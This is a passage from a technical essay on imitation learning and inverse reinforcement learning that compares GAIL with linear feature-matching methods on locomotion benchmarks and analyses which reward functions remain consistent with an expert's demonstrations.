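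| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

FEM matches the expert on Hopper, and GTAL matches GAIL on Walker. GAIL scores far higher than both on the other three tasks. On HalfCheetah, FEM reaches 21%, GTAL 27% and GAIL 101%, where 0% is the random policy's score and 100% is the expert's. On Ant, the two linear methods, FEM and GTAL, do worse than the random policy.

Errors in the estimated expert averages are unlikely to be the main reason, because more demonstrations brought little or no improvement. FEM's return on Ant fell from −2,053 with 4 trajectories to −5,122 with 25. On Humanoid it rose only from 5,093 with 80 trajectories to 5,192 with 240. Two explanations remain. The true reward may lie far outside the span of the basis functions, so a learner can match the expert's averages and still score badly. Or the learner may not have matched the averages. The feature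 gaps at the end of training would distinguish these cases, but Ho and Ermon report only returns.

Ho and Ermon also do not list the basis functions that FEM and GTAL used. The earlier paper by Ho, Gupta and Ermon describes the features for its own four settings, but none of the nine tasks is among them. Ho and Ermon have published their code, experiment specifications and results, so others can investigate this. The GAIL paper alone supports the claim that GAIL beat two particular linear methods, but not that every modest set of features would have failed.

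Besides their cost classes, FEM and GAIL differ in how the cost changes during training. FEM's weight vector has length 1 however small the feature gap is, and its direction can reverse between rounds. In the load-and-speed problem with "fast" as the only feature, the cost of going fast jumps from −1 to +1 as the learner's share of fast episodes passes the expert's 1/2. GAIL's discriminator instead moves by one gradient step per round. As the learner approaches the expert, the optimal D approaches 1/2 everywhere, and the cost becomes nearly constant. It may be easier to adapt a policy to such gradual changes, whatever the cost class.

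GAIL's reward, −log D, is also positive for every state-action pair. On Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, an episode ends if the robot falls, so a learner collects more of this reward just by staying upright, which the true reward also favours. A linear cost can have either sign, so it might make an early fall attractive. This difference in sign cannot explain GAIL's equally clear lead on HalfCheetah, because episodes there have a fixed length.

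A cleaner test would train a logistic classifier on the linear methods' own basis functions. Both methods would then accept the same policies, so any difference in performance would come from the loss and how each method updates the adversary. Chen and colleagues found that 512 fixed features did almost as well as a fully trained network. This suggests that GAIL's advantage depends more on having many varied features than on learning them, though the tasks and training methods differed.

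### How reliable the 2016 scores are

Ho and Ermon averaged each score on the five locomotion tasks over 50 episodes. They also averaged over seven separately trained policies, but only on the four smaller tasks. One lucky or unlucky training run can therefore largely determine a locomotion score. For example, behavioral cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 trajectories but 1,264 with 18. Even so, GAIL outscored both linear methods on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid at every dataset size, which is hard to attribute to chance.

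Simple features already do well on the small tasks, so these tasks cannot show much benefit from a richer class. On Cartpole, FEM, GTAL and GAIL all reached the maximum score of 200 with a single demonstration. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always did better than the other methods on the three classic control tasks, but in their results FEM was slightly ahead on Mountain Car with 1, 4 and 10 trajectories and on Acrobot with 10. These differences are well within the noise. A blog post, *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code* (2017), reports that rerunning the published code on Cartpole and Mountain Car gave results comparable to the paper's, except that GAIL did unexpectedly badly on Cartpole with 7 and 10 trajectories.

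According to the same post, the evaluation used the policy with the best validation score for cloning and the policy from the last iteration for the other methods. If a linear method's costs keep reversing, its last policy may be much worse than an earlier one. Selecting the policy by feature gap instead would not require knowing the true reward.

A high return doesn't prove a close match either. With 25 trajectories on HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 4,840, with a standard deviation of 95 between episodes, while the expert scored 4,463 with a standard deviation of 106. A learner that behaved exactly like the expert would have the same average return, so GAIL's policy must have behaved differently, unless Ho and Ermon evaluated the two differently. On Walker with 11 trajectories, the standard deviation was 39 for GAIL and 846 for the expert, so the learner apparently did not reproduce the expert's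 occasional bad episodes. That is an advantage for walking well but not for predicting what the expert will do.

### Reacher, where cloning did better

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With 4 trajectories, behavioral cloning had an average return of −11.0, compared with −4.1 for the expert and −43.2 for a random policy. GAIL without an entropy bonus scored −67.2, worse than random. An entropy weight λ of 0.001 improved this to −32.4. Ho and Ermon found the improvement statistically significant over repeated training runs, but GAIL remained far behind cloning. With 11 trajectories, the two methods performed about equally well.

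Two features of the task probably explain this. First, episodes last only 50 steps, so a cloned policy has little time to drift away from the demonstrated states, and trajectories of about 50 pairs contain nearly everything the expert did. Second, the target's position is part of the state and changes between episodes. With only four demonstrations, a discriminator can learn to separate the learner's episodes from the expert's by the coordinates of the expert's four targets, regardless of how the arm moves. No policy can choose its target, so this part of the reward gives no information about how to act. With more demonstrations, the targets cover the range better and are less useful for telling the learner from the expert.

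If this explanation is right, a discriminator would do better on Reacher if its inputs left out the target's absolute position but kept its position relative to the arm's tip. Memorization would be harder, and the discriminator could still detect whether the arm reaches the target. A richer function class helps only if the extra functions measure something the policy can change.

### Choosing a divergence

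Ghasemipour and colleagues compared AIRL's reward, log κ, with FAIRL's, −κ log κ, where κ is the expert's occupancy divided by the learner's. They tested both on four locomotion tasks, using 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping one step in twenty, and training with three random seeds. During training, they saved the policy that did best on ten test episodes, then evaluated it on 50 more. They ran each policy both by taking its most likely action and by sampling from its action distribution.

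The table shows the results with 32 demonstrations. In DAgger, the expert provides the right action for states that the learner reaches.

| Task | Cloning, likeliest action | AIRL, likeliest / sampled | FAIRL, likeliest / sampled | DAgger, likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 872 | 8,347 / 7,061 | 8,302 / 7,522 | 8,418 |
| Ant | 147 | 5,984 / 4,406 | 6,365 / 5,442 | 6,978 |
| Walker | 726 | 4,433 / 4,284 | 4,807 / 4,764 | 4,874 |
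| Hopper | 2,253 | 3,425 / 2,524 | 3,428 / 3,415 | 3,460 |

Across the three dataset sizes, FAIRL had the higher average in 9 of 12 comparisons when policies took their most likely action and in all 12 when they sampled actions. These results do not establish that FAIRL's forward KL divergence is the better choice. The experiments used three seeds, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say in a footnote that, with enough tuning, either method can outperform the other.

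The pattern also does not fit the usual account of the two divergences. On Hopper, sampling actions lowered FAIRL's score by only 13 points and AIRL's by 901. FAIRL minimizes forward KL, which should favour covering everything the expert does and so produce a noisier policy that loses more when its actions are sampled. The scale of the rewards may be one reason for the mismatch. If training includes an entropy bonus, larger rewards make the bonus less important and the policy less random, whichever divergence the reward is derived from.

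Both adversarial methods beat cloning by a wide margin. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because the methods match the expert's states as well as its actions, not because of the direction of the KL divergence. They argue that FAIRL does much better than cloning even though both use forward KL. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because FAIRL's policy updates do not follow the gradient of forward KL. DAgger supports their conclusion better. Like cloning, it learns actions by supervised learning, but it trains in states that the learner visits, and its scores are close to those of the adversarial methods.

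The size of the margin over cloning is less trustworthy. Cloning's score on Walker fell from 1,804 with 4 demonstrations to 726 with 32, which suggests a training problem, although Ghasemipour and colleagues gave all methods similar tuning budgets. Discarding 19 of every 20 steps also disadvantages cloning, and someone with a real task would have little reason to do this because collecting the trajectories is usually the hard part.

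The direction of KL should matter little on these tasks, because a policy network can probably come close to the expert's policy, and a locomotion expert trained by reinforcement learning may well have only one gait. Testing whether reverse KL helps a learner commit to a single mode requires experts with several modes. Ke and colleagues reported evidence in favour of such mode-seeking divergences, but Ghasemipour and colleagues note that those experiments used only grid worlds. The locomotion results of Ghasemipour and colleagues do not contradict that evidence, because they come from a different situation.

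Ghasemipour and colleagues also trained policies to match distributions designed by hand, using reverse KL and no demonstrations. In one task, a simulated arm learned to trace a sine curve on an imaginary cylinder. The position of the arm's tip fully describes this task. In a second task, the arm had to push an object, and the target was again a distribution over the tip's position. The resulting policy performed far worse than reinforcement learning with the task's reward. The tip can be in the right places while the object is not, so the chosen features described the pushing task only indirectly.

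### Regularizing the discriminator

A gradient penalty raises the discriminator's loss when its output changes too quickly with its input. When Xu and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty in GAIL, coefficients of 0.1 or 1 gave better policies than 0 or 10. This fits their advice that the discriminator class should be neither too rich for the sample nor too simple.

But the penalty could help even with unlimited demonstrations, because a smoother discriminator also rewards small improvements, as in the example of the learner that drives at 100.1 km/h. Repeating the test with more and more demonstrations could separate the two effects. If the best coefficient falls towards zero, the penalty mainly prevents overfitting. If it stays about the same, the penalty mainly helps by making the reward easier to optimize.

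In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study, implementing more than 50 design choices in one framework and training over 500,000 agents. Regularizers that limit how fast the discriminator's output changes with its input improved performance, but dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, often worked equally well. Dropout switches off random units during training and weight decay keeps the weights small, but neither enforces a particular Lipschitz constant. Regularization therefore appears to matter more than the Wasserstein interpretation that often accompanies gradient penalties.

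In this study, off-policy reinforcement learning, which reuses data from earlier policies, needed fewer interactions than on-policy methods such as TRPO. A new discriminator loss can therefore look better than it is if it is tested with a newer policy optimizer. Ho and Ermon's comparison avoids this problem because all three adversarial methods used TRPO.

Orsini and colleagues also found that results differed greatly between human demonstrations and demonstrations from trained agents. Ho and Ermon took all their locomotion demonstrations from trained agents, as did Ghasemipour and colleagues. A trained agent chooses its actions from the recorded state, often with a network much like the learner's, so the learner can probably represent its policy. A person may act on intentions or memories that the recorded state omits. The best discriminator for imitating a trained agent may therefore work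 poorly for imitating a person.

### Recent work on rewards and features

Researchers usually derive from a divergence the formula that turns a discriminator's output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) searches for the formula instead. A language model proposes candidates, and an evolutionary procedure keeps those that produce the best imitation policies. The resulting method, DAIL, outperformed existing hand-designed formulas, including in environments and with policy optimizers not used in the search.

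This is evidence that the shape of the reward affects training even when the discriminator's task stays the same. If κ = 1 everywhere under an optimal discriminator, any reward that depends only on κ is constant and doesn't favor any change to the policy. DAIL's improvement therefore need not come from comparing more statistics. The paper attributes it to more stable training, which is consistent with the finding that tuning can reverse the ranking of AIRL and FAIRL. Since the reward's shape can affect training in this way, a better return with a new reward formula is only weak evidence that the underlying divergence is better.

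*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) removes the discriminator and uses policy gradient to directly reduce the gap between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations. It relies on successor features, the expected discounted sum of the features that follow a state or state-action pair. Ho, Gupta and Ermon estimated this quantity from trajectories in 2016, whereas the newer method learns to predict it. The method works with standard actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its future returns, and it can learn from a single demonstration without recorded actions. Jain and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods on a range of control tasks.

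These results weaken the case that good imitation requires an adversary. With suitable features and a modern optimizer, matching feature averages can compete with methods that train a discriminator, although the linear methods of 2016 fell far behind on the harder tasks. The guarantee still covers only rewards that the features can express. If the features are learned, the designer doesn't have to choose them by hand, but it is harder to know which rewards they can express.

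## Which reward functions remain possible after matching

A successful match establishes under which reward functions the learner gets the same return as the expert, but not which reward functions explain the expert's behaviour, in the sense that the expert's policy is optimal for them. Discussions of reward ambiguity often conflate these two questions.

A reward r makes the expert optimal if

⟨ρ_E, r⟩ ≥ ⟨ρ, r⟩ for every valid occupancy measure ρ,

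and it gives learner and expert equal returns if ⟨ρ_π, r⟩ = ⟨ρ_E, r⟩. The learner does not appear in the condition for optimality. In the load-and-speed problem, take the learner that goes fast with probability 1/2 whatever the load, which matches the expert on "fast". All four combinations of answers occur:

| Reward of 1 for | Best possible average | Expert | Learner | Expert optimal? | Equal returns? |
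|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| The right speed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| "Heavy" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| "Heavy and fast" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | No | No |

If the learner matches the expert's whole occupancy measure, the two get equal returns under every reward function. That includes a reward of 1 for the wrong speed, under which the expert does as badly as possible. So even a perfect match is no evidence for one reward function over another as an explanation of the expert's behavior.

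### Rewards that rank all policies alike

Some differences between rewards have no effect on the comparison of any two policies. By the flow equations, adding a potential shaping term

u(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

to a reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states.

If every state is reachable, no other change to the reward shifts all returns equally. Suppose that adding h does so.

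1. A policy that gives every action a positive probability reaches every state, so its occupancy measure ρ° is positive everywhere.
2. Let Δ be any table that satisfies the flow equations without their starting term, Σₐ Δ(s, a) = γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) Δ(s′, a′). As before, ρ° + tΔ is the occupancy measure of some policy if t is positive and small enough. Since h shifts the returns of both policies equally, ⟨Δ, h⟩ = 0.
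3. Thus h is orthogonal to every solution of these |S| linear equations, which makes it a weighted sum of their rows of coefficients. The row for state s′ has the entry 1 − γP(s′ | s, a) at pairs with s = s′ and −γP(s′ | s, a) at all others. With weights Φ(s′), the sum at (s, a) is the formula for u.

If some states are unreachable, h can also take any values there.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking of policies, and only combinations of such scaling and shaping do so. If two rewards r and r′ rank all policies alike, the directions Δ that increase ⟨ρ, r⟩ are exactly those that increase ⟨ρ, r′⟩. Each set of directions is a half-space, and the two half-spaces coincide only if r′ = a·r + u, where a is positive and u is a shaping term.

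*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories. Such preferences determine the reward up to positive scaling, changes to its values on unreachable transitions, and shaping whose potential is the same in all starting states. The potential must be the same in those states because a lottery, unlike a policy, can change where a trajectory starts. In the load problem, a reward for "heavy" doesn't affect how anyone should drive the robot, but someone's choice between an episode with a heavy load and one with a light load would reveal it.

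Tran and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if episode lengths are fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose a driver loses 1 per step until arrival and nothing afterwards. If we add 2 to every step before arrival, the driver gains 1 per step and does best by never arriving. This change is not a constant shift in the sense used above, because the reward after arrival is still 0.

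### Rewards that the match covers

Suppose the learner has exactly matched the expert's averages on a class of functions f₁, …, f_k. All rewards then fall into three groups:

1. Shaping terms, including constants. All policies have the same return, so a match adds nothing.
2. Sums r = u + Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ that are not themselves shaping terms. Some policies do better than others, but the learner and the expert earn the same.
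3. All other rewards. The learner may earn more or less than the expert, and the match does not limit the difference.

Within the second group, it does not matter which weights wᵢ are true, for the same reason that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee needs no estimate of w. Two people can disagree about whether the robot should go fast or slow overall, and a learner that matches the expert on the feature "fast" will satisfy both exactly as well as the expert does. Uncertainty about the reward is harmless if every reward that remains possible leads to the same result in the application, which Skalse and colleagues call the application's ambiguity tolerance. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) observes that many papers can ignore the ambiguity for this reason.

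The third group is usually by far the largest. In an environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions, a reward has 4,000 numbers. Shaping accounts for 1,000 dimensions and 15 features add at most 15 more, so the match gives no guarantee on at least 2,985 dimensions. If the expert's occupancy measure is positive everywhere, each reward in this group separates the expert from some matching policy. Otherwise a reward in the group may not, as in the load-and-speed example, where matching the wrong-speed cost alone identifies the expert.

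### The cone of rewards that explain the expert

Matching succeeds on the class of rewards w·"fast", even though the expert is optimal in this class only for w = 0, when every policy is optimal. A policy's average reward is w(x + y)/2, where x and y are the probabilities of going fast with a heavy and with a light load. If w is positive, always going fast earns more than the expert's policy, and if w is negative, always going slow does.

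*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves a general version for linear rewards when the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. If no hyperplane separates the expert's features from the non-expert ones at any step, the zero reward is the only linear reward that makes the expert optimal. When "fast" is the only feature, the expert's choices have the values 0 and 1, and so do the choices it avoids.

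Adding the product feature gives the rewards w₁·"fast" + w₂·"heavy and fast", with average

½ [ (w₁ + w₂) x + w₁ y ].

The expert has x = 0 and y = 1, so it is optimal exactly when

w₁ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0.

These weights form a 45-degree cone in the plane with its tip at zero. One edge points along (0, −1), which penalises going fast with a heavy load. The other points along (1, −1), which rewards going fast with a light load. Every explanation in this class is a mixture of the two, and the expert's behaviour does not determine the proportions.

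A reward's position in the cone affects whether a new policy trained on it will reproduce the expert's behaviour. In the interior, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. On the edge w₁ + w₂ = 0, a policy that goes fast with every light load is optimal whatever it does with heavy loads. At the tip, every policy is optimal, so the reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour but useless for reproducing it.

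For a general environment, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the same set as the normal cone of the set of valid occupancy measures at ρ_E. Linear programming duality makes it explicit. The expert is optimal for r if and only if some function v of the state satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every pair (s, a),

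and (1 − γ) Σₛ p₀(s) v(s) = ⟨ρ_E, r⟩. Let e(s, a) be the amount by which the left side of the inequality exceeds the right. Then r = u − e, where u is the shaping term with potential v. Since ⟨ρ_E, u⟩ equals (1 − γ) Σₛ p₀(s) v(s), the equation says that ⟨ρ_E, e⟩ = 0. As neither factor is ever negative, e must be zero wherever ρ_E is positive.

The rewards that make the expert optimal are the shaping terms minus any non-negative penalty on state-action pairs that the expert never visits. If a deterministic expert visits all 1,000 states of an environment with 4 actions, there are 3,000 such pairs, and the cone of these rewards has the full 4,000 dimensions. Assuming the expert is optimal, fewer rewards can explain its behaviour as that behaviour becomes more varied. If it takes every action in every state at least occasionally, there are no pairs left to penalise, and only the shaping terms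 remain, under which all policies are equally good.

In states that the expert never visits, almost any reward is possible. A driver who always stays on the road gives no evidence about whether driving across a field would be enjoyable. But if the reward in the field is high, the penalty for leaving the road must be large enough that the driver still prefers to stay on it.

Assuming that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability excludes the trivial rewards. The actions it never takes must then be strictly worse, so the penalty e must be strictly positive on them. In the load problem, only the interior of the cone remains, and no w, not even w = 0, explains "fast" alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that such an expert determines the reward only up to transformations that preserve the set of optimal actions.

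Another option is to choose one reward by a rule. The 2025 robustness paper mentions margin maximization, which picks the reward that most clearly separates the expert from competing policies. With a weight vector of length 1, the expert beats "always slow" by w₁/2 and "always fast" by −(w₁ + w₂)/2. The smaller of these gaps is largest at w ≈ (0.45, −0.89), where both kinds of mistake lose the same amount of reward. This is a good reward to train on, but the losses are equal because of the rule, since an expert who cared a hundred times more about heavy loads would have behaved identically.

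Kim and colleagues narrow the set by using several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far it falls short of the best possible average reward. They keep only the rewards consistent with all the limits. Suppose that, alongside the expert, we have a robot that always goes slow and falls short by at most 0.05, in units where the penalty for going fast with a heavy load is 1. The shortfall is w₁/2, so w₁ is at most 0.1, and going fast with a light load matters at most a tenth as much as avoiding speed with a heavy one, which we could not learn from the expert's demonstrations. But the limits have to come from somewhere other than the demonstrations, and if they are too strict, they may exclude the true reward.

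Estimating the whole set, which *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls the feasible set, is also difficult. According to the paper, no method can do so efficiently in environments with many states, even when a linear structure makes other learning problems tractable.

### A larger class leaves fewer matching policies and more explanations

For a class F of reward functions, let M(F) be the set of occupancy measures that match the expert's averages on every function in F, and let E(F) be the set of rewards in F for which the expert is optimal. Suppose F is contained in a larger class G.

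- If a policy matches the expert on every function in G, it does so on every function in F. So M(G) is contained in M(F).
- If the expert is optimal for a reward in F, that reward is also in G, and whether the expert is optimal for it does not depend on the class. So E(F) is contained in E(G).

Enlarging the class thus reduces the ambiguity about behaviour or leaves it unchanged, and it increases the ambiguity about the reward or leaves that unchanged. The load problem shows the movement in both directions:

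| Class of rewards | Policies that match the expert | Rewards in the class that make the expert optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of "fast" | All with x + y = 1 | Zero only |
| Multiples of "heavy and fast" | All with x = 0 | Zero and all negative multiples |
| Weighted sums of both | The expert only | A two-dimensional cone |
| All functions of load and speed | The expert only | A four-dimensional cone |

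Enlarging the class of reward functions can change either the set of policies that match the expert or the set of rewards that explain the expert's behavior, without changing the other. Enlarging the class from the zero reward alone to all multiples of "fast" rules out most policies but adds no explanation. Enlarging it from the weighted sums to all functions adds two dimensions of explanations but leaves the set of policies unchanged, because that set already contains only the expert.

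The two sets are nevertheless connected. If E(F) contains a reward for which the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E is the only optimum, then M(F) contains only the expert, because a matching policy earns the same under that reward and is therefore optimal too. The converse also holds if the expert is deterministic in the states it visits and F contains all weighted sums of its members. In that case, if every direction in which a change of policy can move the occupancy measure away from ρ_E changes at least one average in F, a standard separation theorem gives a reward in F whose average falls in all of these directions. Under these conditions, matching guarantees exact imitation if and only if F contains a reward that only ρ_E maximizes. This sharpens Ho and Ermon's remark that apprenticeship learning forces the expert's policy to be encoded as an element of the cost class.

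The condition is sufficient for any expert, but it is not necessary when the expert's policy is stochastic. If the expert picks the wrong speed 10% of the time, no reward makes its policy the only optimum, but matching both features still forces the learner to pick the wrong speed 10% of the time.

The more closely GAIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, the less we can infer about the expert's reward from the final discriminator. After an exact match, the optimal discriminator gives a constant cost, under which every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

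### When the expert's randomness is informative

An expert who sometimes errs reveals more if the errors follow a known rule. Suppose that the expert maximizes its return plus λ times its causal entropy, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If V is the expert's value function, solving the soft dynamic programming equations for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π_E(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

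Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function v of the state can replace V here. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward with v as its value function and π_E as its optimal policy. We can check this by substituting that reward into the soft dynamic programming equations. The Q-value is then λ log π_E(a | s) + v(s), and since the action probabilities sum to 1, the softened maximum λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) is v(s). So v solves the equations, and it is the only solution because γ is below 1.

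The last two terms of the formula are a shaping term with potential v, so shaping is the only ambiguity left. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. The reward has |S||A| numbers and the policy has |S|(|A| − 1) independent ones, so |S| remain free. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the possible rewards form a 1,000-dimensional set. If the expert were deterministic and we knew only that it was optimal, the set would have 4,000 dimensions.

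Cao and colleagues contrast this with the older result that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every environment. For an expert who is optimal in one fixed environment, shaping does not account for every reward function that remains possible, because the penalties on unvisited state-action pairs can also vary. Under the entropy model they cannot vary in this way, because the expert sometimes takes every action, and the frequencies measure how much worse each action is.

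In the load problem, suppose that λ = 1 and the expert picks the wrong speed 10% of the time with either load. For each load, the right speed must then be worth log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 more than the wrong one. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, then w₁ = 2.20 and w₁ + w₂ = −2.20, so the cone shrinks to the single point (2.20, −4.39). If the expert errs 10% of the time with heavy loads but only 1% with light ones, w₁ rises to 4.60, and mistakes with light loads reduce the reward about twice as much as mistakes with heavy loads.

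This precision depends on knowing λ. Tran and colleagues note that a rescaled reward can produce the same observed behavior if the scale of the noise changes with it. Without λ, the weights could therefore lie anywhere on the ray from the origin through (2.20, −4.39). Their ratio is still known, but we can't tell whether the expert has large weights and a lot of noise or small weights and little noise.

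As the feature class grows, behavioural ambiguity still shrinks and reward ambiguity still grows, but the growth in reward ambiguity is limited. With "fast" as the only feature, no weight explains the expert who errs 10% of the time, since w₁ would have to equal both 2.20 and −2.20. Adding "heavy and fast" gives one explanation, and any others that a larger class adds differ from it only by shaping.

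Economists knew of this ambiguity before it appeared in machine learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the theorem to both Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to continuous states and actions and finite horizons. There too, the reward is determined up to shaping and its values on state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

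For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also identify which changes to the weights cannot be detected from the data. The advantage of an action is how much more it earns than the policy's average from the same state. The curvature of the training loss along any direction of the weights is proportional to the average squared advantage under the reward defined by that direction. The curvature is zero exactly when the change amounts to shaping, apart from state-action pairs that are never visited. For instance, if "heavy" were a third feature, both speeds would have zero advantage under it, and no number of demonstrations would determine its weight.

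Where the curvature is positive but small, the weights are identifiable in principle but hard to estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error shrinks like 1/n for n demonstrated trajectories, but that error is weighted by the curvature, so the weights themselves can still be far off. Suppose there are 500 demonstrations with each load. If the expert errs 10% of the time, the standard error of each estimated log-ratio is about 0.15, compared with a true value of 2.20. If it errs 0.1% of the time, there is a 61% chance of seeing no errors with a given load, and the best-fitting penalty is then infinite. A nearly perfect expert is easy to imitate here, but we can learn little from its demonstrations about how strong its preferences are.

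### Rewards that also depend on the next state

Everything so far concerns rewards r(s, a). If the reward can also depend on the next state, the expert's behaviour narrows it down even less. Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of an entropy-maximizing expert then determines the reward only up to shaping and redistribution over next states that preserves the expected reward of each state-action pair. They find the same ambiguity for a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who makes random errors now but evaluates each action as if all later choices were optimal.

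Suppose a load arrives intact nine times out of ten when the robot goes fast. A reward of 1 for an intact load and 0 for a broken one averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for an intact load and 9 for a broken one. If the reward can also depend on the action, the same substitution works for going slow. We then cannot tell from the expert's behaviour in this environment whether the expert wants the loads intact or broken. This doesn't matter for imitation in the same environment, because both rewards give every policy the same return.

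### Assumptions that remove the shaping term

To obtain a single reward, one has to add an assumption that fixes the potential. In econometrics, a common one is that the reward of a reference action a₀ is known, for example zero, in every state. The formula for r then gives

v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′) = −λ log π_E(a₀ | s),

one linear equation for each state. Because γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. The weighted sums of "fast" and "heavy and fast" make this assumption implicitly, because both features are zero when the robot goes slow. That is why the entropy model picked out a single point. Nothing in the demonstrations shows that going slow is worth the same with both loads.

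*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by a least-squares criterion and proves how accurately finite data can recover it. As the number of demonstrations grows, the estimate converges to the selected reward, which may differ from the expert's own.

One can also restrict the reward to depend only on the state, so that it influences the choice of action only through where the actions lead. In a deterministic environment, call two states linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if every two states are connected by a chain of such links. Fu and colleagues gave a similar condition in their 2018 work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, but Cao and colleagues find that it did not state the role of the actions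 precisely enough.

A board game in which two players alternate turns does not meet the condition. Adding c to the reward in every position on one player's turn and subtracting c/γ in every position on the other's leaves the differences between policies' returns unchanged. The assumption of a state-only reward is also demanding, because most policies cannot be explained by any such reward. In the load problem, nothing follows the choice of speed, so a state-only reward cannot explain any preference between slow and fast.

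Finite episodes can provide the missing information without restricting the reward to states. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this for deterministic environments in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions. They assume that the reward does not change over time and that the reward at the end of the episode is known. In the last step, the expert's choices depend only on immediate rewards. Suppose that in some state the expert takes two actions equally often at the last step, but one step earlier it chooses the action that leads to state B 73% of the time and the one that leads to state C 27% of the time. With λ = 1 and no discounting, B must be worth 1 more than C with one step to go. Given enough variety in the available transitions, such comparisons determine the whole reward up to a constant. They are not possible for a stationary expert with an infinite horizon, because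 it behaves the same way at every step.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the constant as a degree of freedom that observing experts' policies can never remove, even with several experts in different environments.

### How much depends on the model of the expert

The expert in the earlier example picks the wrong speed 10% of the time with either load. If we assume that it is optimal, only zero weights explain its behavior, so it must be indifferent to speed. If we instead assume that it maximizes entropy with λ = 1, its weights are (2.20, −4.39), and it cares about speed with both loads. The data and the policy that matches them are the same under both assumptions.

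Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the standard models of behaviour are simple forms of noisy optimality, which people do not fit exactly. They consider this much less important for imitation, where the inferred preferences only have to help produce the right behaviour, than for finding out what a person wants. For example, the load-and-speed expert might misread the scale one time in ten but never move fast with a load it believes is heavy. The reward inferred under the entropy model would then show a moderate dislike of fast heavy loads, even though the expert carries them only by mistake. Tran and colleagues warn of this kind of error, saying that a learned reward can absorb the expert's beliefs and constraints when states are omitted.

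## When the remaining reward ambiguity matters

A learner that matches the expert doesn't need to identify which possible reward is the true one, as long as it stays in the environment of the demonstrations. The choice of reward can matter when someone uses a reward inferred from the demonstrations to train a new policy in a different environment.

The load-and-speed example used rewards of the form w₁·"fast" + w₂·"heavy and fast". The weights (1, −1.5) and (1, −10) both lie in the cone that makes the expert optimal. Going fast with a light load earns 1 under both, while going fast with a heavy load earns −0.5 under the first and −9 under the second. If the robot can choose a speed for each load, both rewards lead to the expert's policy, even if heavy loads become more common.

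Suppose the scale breaks, so the policy must use the same speed for both loads. Always going slow earns 0 under either reward. Always going fast earns (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 under the first reward and (1 − 9)/2 = −4 under the second, so going fast is best under the first and going slow is best under the second. The demonstrations can't show which reward is correct because the expert never goes fast with a heavy load. Margin maximization doesn't help either, because it picks weights proportional to (1, −2), under which both policies earn 0.

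Potential shaping can also do harm when the transitions change. A shaping term depends on the original environment's transition probabilities, so in another environment it may no longer shift all returns equally. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both lead back to S. Returning from A earns 1 and returning from B earns −1, so the best policy always chooses a. With γ = 1 for simplicity, a shaping term can move these rewards one step earlier, so that choosing a at S earns 1, choosing b earns −1, and the return trips earn nothing. Each round trip still earns the same total. But if the two actions swap their effects, the true reward favours b, which now leads to A, while the shaped reward still favours a. A policy trained on the shaped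 reward then earns a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

### The discriminator as a reward

GAIL trains its policy on −log D, but the final discriminator is not a reliable reward to use elsewhere. At a perfect match, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 on every state-action pair that the learner and expert visit. Its output on all other pairs doesn't affect its loss, so it can take any value there. In the load problem, these unconstrained pairs are "heavy and fast" and "light and slow", whose rewards determine which single speed is better.

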